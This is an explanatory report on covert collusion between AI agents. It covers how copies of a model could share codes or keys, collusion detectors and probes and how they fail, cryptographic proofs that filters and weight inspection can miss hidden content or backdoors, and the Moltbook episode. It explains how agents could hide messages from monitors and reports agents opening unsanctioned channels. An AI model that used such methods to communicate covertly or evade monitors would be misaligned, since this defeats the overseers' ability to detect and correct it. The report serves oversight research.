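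Coordination was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the receiver knew there was a signal to find and the checking model looked only for obvious markers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score therefore shows that its copies share strong habits of interpretation, but not that they could get past a monitor searching for hidden signals.

### Where two agents could get a shared secret

Agents can share a convention, such as which of two synonyms means "yes", without sharing a key. An overseer who thinks of the convention can read the message too, so a key has to be something the overseer cannot guess. Two agents that pick long random keys separately will practically never pick the same one, so they have to get the key from something they have in common.

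Copies of a model with **identical weights** can share conventions without arranging them first, because they tend to make the same choice when several options are equally good. Game theorists call the option that stands out a Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station. Coordinating this way becomes less reliable as the copies have to match on more choices. If two copies have an even chance of matching on each of four independent choices, they will match on all four only one time in 16.

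The developer has the same weights, so it can check a suspicious message by showing it to another copy and seeing whether the message changes what that copy does. Asking the copy what the message means would be less reliable, because the copy might have the same reason to conceal the answer.

A developer could also run the agents on different models, since Shirnin and Kudelya found that coordination was weaker across model types. But mixing models may also make collusion harder to detect. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor of agents' internal states in a simulated auction. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the monitor scored 0.993 on average when all the bidders ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different ones.

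**Common training data** could give even unrelated models a shared secret. Their training data includes many of the same public texts, so two agents could in principle take a key from a text they had both memorised. The overseer can obtain public texts too, but would have to know which one to try. Filtering can remove explanations of steganography, but no developer could remove all the text that its model's training data shares with another model's.

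**Shared files** can contain material that was not in any agent's training data, including a key that one agent left for another. They are the easiest source to control because a developer can give agents separate storage, allow only approved connections, and record everything the agents read and write.

Repeated contact lets agents recover from failed attempts. Two agents with a 1 in 16 chance of matching would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 72 percent of the time, if they made a fresh choice each time and could tell when they had succeeded. Contact also lets them use public-key encryption, which doesn't require them to share a secret in advance. An overseer can clear agents' memories between tasks, change which agents work together and limit how many messages they exchange. These measures also make legitimate teamwork harder, so a developer has to decide how much contact the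 job requires.

### Detecting collusion from the outside

These controls work best when one developer runs all the agents. On a procurement platform, competing suppliers might each run their own agent, and some of those agents might secretly agree on who wins each contract and at what price. The platform's operator sees the bids but not the models behind them, and every bid may look reasonable.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a statistical detector for secret communication between agents. It uses the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and does not require the overseer to know the code they use to communicate.

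One test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if the phrasing of one supplier's bid helps to predict which rival will win, the phrasing may be carrying a message. A separate test shuffles the agents' identities many times and recalculates the result. If the real record shows a stronger pattern than 99 percent of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The overseer would also have to allow for differences between suppliers, since one with lower costs will win more often than its rivals even without collusion.

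The detector also looks for unusual wording, regular timing and odd patterns of tool use. It combines all five signals into a score and raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all scores from groups known to be honest. The overseer sets the cut-off to give a false alarm rate of 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

Ghanem plans to test the detector in simulated procurement, peer review and code review, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. The colluders would repeatedly revise their code to lower the detector's score. The paper, submitted in August 2026, contains no measurements. Ghanem labels all its performance figures as placeholders, so the method's detection rate is unknown and the false alarm rates are targets.

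The paper does derive a ceiling on what any detector with the same information could achieve:

```
detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε / 2)
```

Here ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005 and the false alarm rate is 1 percent, no detector can catch more than 6 percent of the collusion. If the same small difference recurs independently over 100 rounds, ε rises to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51 percent. If the overseer sees only a random quarter of those messages, the limit falls to 26 percent. A real detector could do much worse than these limits.

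Ghanem thinks the hardest agents to catch are those that communicate by choosing which true statements to make, because their wording stays normal. The detector would also struggle with agents that send very little in each round or spread a message over several sessions. If the detector starts afresh with each session, it may never gather enough evidence, so Ghanem suggests linking each agent's sessions. Colluding agents with access to tools have more places to hide a message.

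### Comparing what happens inside several agents

A developer that runs all the agents can also examine their internal activity. The University of Oxford's Witt Lab tested this approach, citing a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents set up unsanctioned channels between themselves. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), the lab trained a probe to score how closely each agent's internal activity resembled that of a colluding agent.

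The researchers then compared five ways of combining the evidence from a group. The simplest takes the highest individual score. Another, for a group of four, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, the difference is 1.9. If all four agents score 2, perhaps because the subject resembles a conspiracy, the difference is 0. Another method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' internal activity is as they process the same conversation, since sending or reading hidden signals may disturb that similarity.

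The researchers trained the probe on simulated committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. They then tested it, without retraining, on six other kinds of group work, including code review and stock analysis, and on blackjack. In the blackjack games, one agent counted cards and used a code hidden in ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The pair agreed on a new code before each set of hands.

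The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The results depended heavily on the method:

| Model | Other group work: best and worst method | Blackjack: best and worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 and 0.73 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 and 0.48 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 and 0.58 | 1.00 and 0.76 |
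| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 and 0.56 | 0.99 and 0.40 |

The best blackjack scores are high, but an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which would work. For GPT-OSS, the method that scored 0.99 on blackjack was the weakest of the five on the original committee task, so an overseer relying on the training examples would have chosen a different one.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when false alarms are kept low. For the other group work, the best method caught only 38 percent of the collusion at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, that would mean about 26 false alarms for every real case caught. In blackjack, one method caught every colluding game without a false alarm, but the test included only 20 honest games. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 14 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging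 none of them.

Reading the blackjack conversations worked much less well. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Even with examples of collusion to learn from, a Claude Sonnet monitor caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

The blackjack test is the most relevant to hidden messages because the signals had to pass through text that everyone could read. But the researchers removed the key problem, agreeing on a code, by giving the agents a private channel in which to do it. The test shows that using a code can leave traces inside a model, but it doesn't show that isolated agents could have agreed on one.

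### Whether the probes detect a decision or an instruction

In the Witt Lab's training examples, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the instructions and giving all the agents the same final prompt, but the colluding agents had still read the secret instructions.

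Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested collusion probes by adding agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. They simulated 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 groups without collusion, in committees of three to eight agents, and scored each group before it voted. After a vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had chosen the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, so a monitor tested at that stage might only be detecting the result.

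| Monitor | Collusion caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on the Witt Lab's examples | 7% |
| Best language model reading the conversation | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusing agents among the honest examples | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by the Witt Lab's method on their own data, it could not distinguish colluding agents from those that had refused. After they included refusals in the training data, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again. The probe had relied mostly on the instruction, although some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar kind of input.

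The researchers trained a probe on decisions by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose whether to collude. This probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction, which suggests it had detected something about the choice itself. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it still missed more than half of the collusion, and training on more examples did not help.

A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the overseer cannot see them, such as when an attacker has slipped one into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that come from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to collude without mentioning collusion in their prompts, and the probe that had caught 86 percent almost always scored those agents higher than honest ones. At its original alarm threshold, it flagged every colluding group but also 21 to 28 percent of the honest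 ones. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the colluding groups. An overseer would have to reset the thresholds for each new setting, using groups known to be honest.

Agents that know about the probes may be harder to catch. With one method of combining the scores, detection fell from 87 to 71 percent when the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody had trained these agents to defeat the probe, which would be a harder test.

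The evidence is weakest for collusion that arises without instructions. Rose and colleagues tested their detection methods on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work but, because of a software fault, could not see enough of it to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers counted at least one agent's behaviour as collusion. Their best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or shown poor judgement.

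Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on a different set of episodes from the same kind of experiment. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In the Witt Lab's version, a language model found such statements in only 2 of the 229 rounds, so an overseer could not rely on agents to reveal their collusion.

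## Proofs that filters and inspection can miss hidden content

The agents in the collusion tests had to share something that the overseer lacked, such as a code or a key. Extra computing power can serve the same purpose. If a message takes a lot of computation to decode, a monitor with little computing power may be unable to read it, while a more powerful model can. Cryptographers have used this idea to prove limits on monitors that check only a model's inputs and outputs. They have also proved that someone who examines a model's weights can miss behaviour that its trainer hid there.

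### Small filters around large models

A filter is a monitor that can block what it reads. An input filter checks a request before the model sees it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user does. Filters are easy to update. When someone finds a new way to get forbidden information out of a model, the company can adjust the filter instead of retraining the model, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains. But every request has to pass through the filter, so a large filter would slow the service and raise its price.

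Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a small filter could work in principle. Their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), gives Meta's Llama Guard 4 as an example. That filter has about 12 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the leading models.

In their definition, a filter may learn from data and from the model's answers to test prompts. Once in use, it sees only text, not the model's weights, and runs significantly faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success.

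### Messages that take a set amount of work to open

The proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes a set amount of work to open. The sender can create it quickly, but the reader has to do a long series of calculations to open it. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

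In a toy version, the reader starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

```
2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16
```

The last number, 16, is the key to the message. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power of 1,024. The sender knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can use a standard theorem as a shortcut. They divide 1,024 by 6 × 10, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With numbers this small, the results of the squarings soon repeat, which gives the reader a shortcut too. A real puzzle replaces 77 with a number so large that nobody can feasibly factor it, and it can require billions of squarings.

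Suppose a filter can use 10^9 steps on each prompt, the model can use 10^12, and opening a hidden message requires solving a puzzle that takes 10^10 steps. The filter runs out of time after a tenth of the work, and a partly solved puzzle gives it no useful information. The model can open the message with 1 percent of its available steps.

The theorem may require a wider gap than the example has between the filter's budget and the number of steps needed to open the puzzle. If a puzzle takes t steps to open, the theorem covers filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a number below 1 that the theorem does not specify. The puzzle in this message takes 10^10 steps. If ε is 0.9, the limit is 10^9 steps, as in the example. If ε is 0.5, the limit is only 100,000 steps, and the theorem does not cover a filter with a budget of 10^9.

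### What the theorems establish

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues states that, for any source of innocent prompts that vary enough, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. As in perfectly secure steganography, the encrypted content replaces the random choices used to generate an ordinary text, so each harmful prompt reads as a fluent, harmless request rather than a puzzle. The sender and the model don't need to share a key.

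Related theorems cover other arrangements:

| The filter's task | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Block harmful prompts when sender and model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions |
| Block harmful prompts when the model has a public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption |
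| Block harmful answers | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Rewrite prompts to make them safe | All efficient filters limited to certain edits | A watermark that survives those edits |

"Efficient" here means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When the model has a key, giving the filter more computing time within that limit does not help. In the public-key case, the filter fails even though it also has the public key.

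The result in the last row implies that paraphrasing may not disable a hidden trigger. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a model's owner prove that a text came from the model. If a watermark can survive a certain range of edits, so can a hidden trigger, provided that the sender and the model share a key. The trigger would then still work after a paraphraser made only those edits.

The theorem about answers concerns cases where harm is hard to judge, since a filter could block anything obviously harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. The proof treats harm as something measured in the outside world, possibly with far more computation than the filter has. The model quickly locks the harmful content in a puzzle, which is eventually solved in the outside world.

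For two agents, this would mean that a receiver with more time than the monitor could read a message the monitor had let through. But the proof uses a measure of harm chosen to suit the model. It shows that undetectable harmful answers are possible, but doesn't show whether ordinary harmful answers resemble them.

### How far the results apply to real models

Ball and colleagues prove that an unfilterable model exists by designing one. It searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and obeys the instructions inside. They acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that such weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

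They also argue that an outside body without access to a model's weights cannot rule out that the model is badly behaved, so its filter would have to work for every model. One counterexample defeats that guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a filter will fail on a particular model. Quanta Magazine's headline that AI protections will always have holes overstates the theorem.

A language model would also have trouble solving a real puzzle unaided. As with strong steganography, the calculation is far too long for one pass through the model's layers. Writing out billions of squarings would take an extremely long chain of thought, and running them in a code terminal would leave a trace in the log.

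Researchers are still studying how large the gap in computing power has to be. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) examined attacks that fool every defender in a given class. They found that when the attacker's resources are the square of the defender's (10^12 steps against 10^6, for example), every learnable classification task has either an attack of this kind or a defence. For content-generation tasks, this result no longer holds if the gap is less than quadratic.

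### What an overseer can still do

The easiest response is to refuse unreadable content. This stops open ciphers and strings of random characters, but it also blocks legitimate work, because agents routinely handle compressed files, encrypted data and passwords. It does nothing against content hidden in ordinary sentences. An overseer could also restrict what an agent may write, although few useful agents could work under a rule as strict as choosing one of 16 fixed replies. Under that rule, an agent can hide at most 4 bits in each reply. That is too few to fit a puzzle in a single reply, and the theorem's assumption that innocent text varies enough no longer holds.

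An overseer could also use as much computation as the model. That would remove the gap on which the main theorem depends, but it could roughly double the computation needed for every answer, so a developer might monitor only a sample of the traffic. If the monitor checked 1 percent of messages at random and recognised hidden content whenever it looked, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a sender who hid 300 messages, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one who hid a single message. Stored logs help too, because a time-lock puzzle only delays the reader. An overseer who knew where to look could open the message later, though perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

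Ball and colleagues also point out that someone has to make sure an equally powerful filter is itself safe. They discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems that explain the world but pursue no goals would serve as guardrails for more dangerous agents. Bengio's group accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that a developer may trust a model to give verdicts without trusting it to act.

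The theorems apply only to filters outside the model, so they don't rule out finding hidden content by inspecting the model's internals. This white-box inspection has already recovered reasoning that a model wrote in a simple cipher. However, the tools are still immature, and outsiders could use them only if companies shared weights that they guard closely.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing power comparable to the model's and access to its architecture and weights. They think government auditors should have that access, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorems support the view that an outside filter that uses much less computing power than the model cannot guarantee safety, but they do not prove that equal computing power and full access would be enough.

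### Backdoors that survive inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that full access to a model can fail to reveal a backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but plants a backdoor in it and keeps the key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

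The paper gives one construction that works for any model but hides the backdoor only from people who cannot see the weights. The company adds a check for a digital signature, so the model behaves normally unless the application contains a valid one. If one in 2^100 possible applications contained a valid signature, and the bank tried a billion at random, its chance of finding one would be less than 1 in 10^21. Even someone who had several applications that trigger the backdoor could not produce a new one without the key.

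Another construction hides the backdoor from people who can examine everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network that begin with a layer of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but chooses those numbers to contain a secret pattern. Any efficient test that could distinguish them from ordinary random numbers would also solve a problem that cryptographers consider too hard.

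*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two limits of the 2022 result: large language models have many layers, and their weights after training do not follow a known random distribution. Later researchers extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unintelligible without changing what it does. This technique is still impractical.

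*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea of undetectable backdoors to networks with many layers, where even testers with unlimited computing power can't detect them. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same. The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must not exaggerate or erase differences too much.

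Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs that produce nearly identical outputs. A tester with unlimited time could find such a pair by trying every possibility, but finding one would not prove that anyone had planted it. The trainer's advantage is already knowing where a pair is. The theorem limits how much the honest and backdoored networks can differ statistically. If that difference were 0.1, a tester guessing whether a given network was backdoored would be right at most 55 percent of the time. The limit shrinks as the first layer compresses more, but the researchers have not yet calculated it for networks of practical sizes.

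Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for fully visible models, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its owner gains nothing from it.

### Whether a model could plant a backdoor in itself

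The adversary in all these proofs is whoever trains the model. That person chooses the random numbers or sets the weights, and keeps a key. A model in training doesn't choose the random numbers or set its own weights, which change in response to examples and rewards. It also has no obvious place to hide a key from the developer.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides some evidence that training on examples cannot produce this kind of protection. The paper considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels, which mark the inputs that should trigger the bad behaviour. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard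 for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models followed it on new inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, accuracy for both stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

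Kaneko did not study models that try to deceive their developers, but the same reasoning suggests that a trigger learned from ordinary examples would not have cryptographic protection. The developer would still need representative examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get if the model misbehaves only rarely.

A model might behave well in training so that it can behave differently later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, treats such a model as having a backdoor whose trigger is any sign that training is over. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. It also points out that most trained networks are already hard to understand, so a backdoor might be hard to find even if it uses no cryptography.

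An AI agent that trains another model, however, would have the same powers as the dishonest company if it chose the random numbers or edited the weights. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that when the training procedure is standard, the client can defend itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the procedure. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. This defence is also much harder to apply when the client depends on the trainer to design the procedure, as a developer might if it left AI research to agents.

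### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

An overseer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to detect whether a particular input triggers one. ARC studied this as a game in which the trigger is a random input. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote among them. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and each new model learns from 10,000 examples, each has only about a 1 percent chance of being trained on a trigger. The new models therefore learn the normal behaviour, and if the suspect model's answer to an input differs from the majority vote, that input is probably a trigger.

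A defender with unlimited computing power wins this game if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. ARC proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can beat a defender with limited computing power. ARC also doubts that the voting method would work against a deceptive model, whose trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was still in training. The new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. ARC is more hopeful about watching the whole training process, since anyone with the attacker's key could easily expose the backdoor used in ARC's proof.

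Other defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it, and the 2022 paper examined two of them. Further training may fail, because the researchers could build signature backdoors that survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but the defender has to know how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method with stronger guarantees for some tasks. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for three results:

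```
a = x + u
b = y − u
answer = a + b
```

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three results are right. That happens about 61 percent of the time (0.85^3). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 99 percent of the time. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer for one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

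Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a shallow decision tree. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or make assumptions about the model that they can't check. The researchers call the results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. To use the method on a language model, an overseer would need to turn each question into random-looking questions whose answers determine the original answer. This is possible for arithmetic, but most of the tasks people give agents have no such structure.

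## Moltbook and the calls for private channels between agents

In late January 2026, posts on Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents, seemed to show agents asking in plain English for a way to communicate that no human could read. Many news reports treated the posts as a sign that machines were starting to conspire, but much of the evidence for this was discredited within days. The tool the posts described, end-to-end encryption, is widely available, so it still matters what each overseer could no longer see if agents used it.

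### A social network for agents

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Its homepage told humans they were welcome to observe. Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, started the site. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model wide access to its owner's computer. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also worked as personal assistants and coding tools.

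An agent could join Moltbook only if its owner signed it up, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. The owner also supplied files that shaped the agent's posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files set out the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners may have left their agents a lot of freedom. A post about wanting privacy could therefore come from the model's own tendencies, the owner's instructions or both.

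Moltbook had about 37,600 registered agents when Gizmodo described it. Its homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, or fewer than five posts and comments per agent. The agent counts overstate the number of independent participants, because one person added a large batch of agents in the first few days. In a later count, just over 200,000 agents had a verified human owner.

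Some agents wrote that humans were watching their conversations and sharing them on other networks. Others proposed a messaging platform with end-to-end encryption, so that neither humans nor the platform's server could read the messages. One agent claimed to have built such a platform, but when Gizmodo visited the site, there appeared to be nothing there.

Newspapers and websites were less cautious. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that agents were spontaneously discussing private channels and that one had urged others to invent a secret language. The New York Post said in a headline that bots were plotting humanity's downfall (quoted in Reason, 2026).

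### What the checks found

On 31 January, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his findings on the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. One of the first two posts urged agents to create their own language, and according to Reason, the bot's owner was promoting an app for messages between AIs. Stewart had no obvious motive to play the story down, since his institute is best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

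Stewart checked only three screenshots, and Gizmodo had seen agents propose encrypted messaging on the site itself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a preprint by Ning Li, made a broader check, using posting times as evidence of who was behind six viral episodes. An agent left to itself tends to post at regular intervals, so irregular timing suggests that a person stepped in. According to the results quoted by Complex, three of the six episodes began with accounts whose timing suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two began with accounts that had posted too little to classify. Li found no episode that clearly began with an autonomous agent. However, timing is indirect evidence, which can suggest that a person prompted an agent but not whether the person chose the words.

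Even a real post on Moltbook was weak evidence of who wrote it, because anyone with the right API key (a password that lets a program use an online service) could post as a registered agent. The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its main database unsecured. According to Fortune (2026), an intruder could use a single key in the website's code to get about 1.5 million agents' passwords, read their private messages, and rewrite posts without logging in.

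Some of the posts probably did come from agents that nobody had told to ask for privacy. Dhruv Batra, who helped run a 2017 experiment at Facebook in which chatbots drifted away from English, told Kahn that people were reading intentions into behaviour with a mechanical explanation. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction about scheming robots and many requests by Reddit users to continue a conversation in private. A model that writes as a bot on a forum for bots is likely to produce something similar. Once one agent has posted about secrecy, other agents read the post before they reply, which makes further posts on the subject more likely.

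The 2017 chatbots drifted from English for a different reason. Researchers from Facebook and Georgia Tech trained them to negotiate over books, hats and balls, and rewarded good deals but not good English. One bot would write "i i can i i i everything else" to claim three items and leave the rest. The researchers adjusted the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, though newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear.

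Kahn argues that this could not have happened on Moltbook, because the weights of the models there no longer changed. That rules out one way for a private language to develop, but agents can also pick up new words from the messages they read. Kahn also points out that imitation alone may be dangerous, because these agents could act on their owners' computers. For example, an agent could open a private channel by installing a real messaging program, even if it was only imitating a fictional conspirator.

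### Private messaging was available anyway

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Controversy surrounding Moltbook obscures its very real, novel, unexpressed and rapidly emerging safety risks*, called Stewart's debunking a little misleading. Regardless of what the screenshots showed, agents had at least one tool for private messages, ClaudeConnect. The agent that advertised it on Moltbook had said openly that it worked for the app's creator, and the post argued that a commercial motive did not make the tool fake.

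The reply is right about ClaudeConnect, and right that nobody was responsible for what happened between hundreds of thousands of agents with separate owners. Its argument that some secret collusion is probably taking place among nearly three million agents is weaker. That total included many duplicates, and the post gives no figures for how many agents used ClaudeConnect or what they used it for. It acknowledges that the tool might have had negligible uptake.

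### How end-to-end encryption works

An ordinary messaging service protects a message on its way to the server and again on its way to the receiver, but the server can read it in between. With end-to-end encryption, only the two ends have the key. They can create one together even though the server passes on everything they send. The standard method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, works like this with very small numbers:

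1. Both agents use the public numbers 5 and 23.
2. Agent A secretly picks 6. It raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
3. Agent B secretly picks 9, does the same with 5 to the power of 9, and sends the remainder, 11.
4. Each agent raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, and again keeps the remainder.

```
A calculates:   11^6 mod 23 = 9
B calculates:    8^9 mod 23 = 9
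```

Both get 9, because both have in effect calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 9. They use 9 as the key. A encrypts its message, the server forwards the scrambled text, and B decrypts it. The server has seen 5, 23, 8 and 11, but neither secret number. It could find the secrets here by trying all the possibilities, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

The server's operator can defeat this method by replacing the numbers the agents send each other, agreeing on a separate key with each agent, and reading every message that passes through. To detect this, messaging apps let two people compare a short code some other way, such as in person. Agents that skipped this check would have privacy only as long as the operator chose not to interfere.

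### Who would lose sight of what

End-to-end encryption hides a message from everyone between the two ends. The people who run the agents are at the ends, so encryption would not hide the agents' messages from them. Much of the alarm about Moltbook wrongly assumed that encryption would hide the messages from all humans.

| Who is looking | Ordinary private messages | With end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
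| Operator of the network | Full text | Scrambled text, sender, receiver, time and approximate length |
| Intruder with access to the server | Full text | The same as the operator |
| Person who runs either agent | Full text, if the logs are complete | Full text, if the logs are complete |
| Company that runs either model | Text that the model reads or writes | Text that the model reads or writes |

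An agent normally writes its message as text and passes it to a program that encrypts it. Another program decrypts it for the receiving agent. Both agents' working text therefore contains the readable message, so a complete log from either side is enough to recover everything the two exchanged, without breaking any encryption. The LessWrong post warns that agents could decide what to tell their owners about private conversations, but even if an agent leaves things out of a summary, its owner can still read the log.

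That safeguard works only if the log exists and someone reads it. A hobbyist may not have turned logging on, and an agent with wide access to its owner's computer may be able to delete the file. Reading complete logs is also slow. METR, a non-profit that investigates AI incidents, examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning for one inquiry in 2026, according to *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026). Few owners of a personal assistant would review logs on anything like that scale.

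If agents used end-to-end encryption, the network's operator could no longer read and compare all their messages, and no single owner could do so in its place. If a thousand agents with a thousand owners each contributed a small part to a plan, each owner would see only a few messages, which might look harmless. The operator could still see that these agents had suddenly started to exchange messages, but not what the messages were about.

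The operator also loses the chance to remove malicious messages. One analysis cited by Kahn found that 2.6 percent of Moltbook posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. At that rate, an agent that read 100 random posts would have about a 93 percent chance of reading at least one with such instructions. A network can scan public posts for them but not messages it can't read, so each agent's owner would have to check those messages.

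There are also good reasons to encrypt messages between agents. The private messages that Wiz found in Moltbook's database would have been unreadable if the agents had used end-to-end encryption. Personal assistants handle their owners' appointments, addresses and passwords, which an owner may reasonably want to keep from a website's operator. Encryption need not weaken oversight if the software at each end keeps a readable copy that the agent cannot alter.

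### Slang in the simulated towns

Reports about agents often use "encryption" for any language that humans find hard to follow. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), for example, applies the term "language encryption" to a Moltbook agent's proposal to replace English with a compact notation of 256 basic symbols. The agent complained that English was wordy and ambiguous and used too many tokens, and other agents quickly joined in. The notation had no key, and the proposal was on a public website, so an overseer could learn it the same way the agents did.

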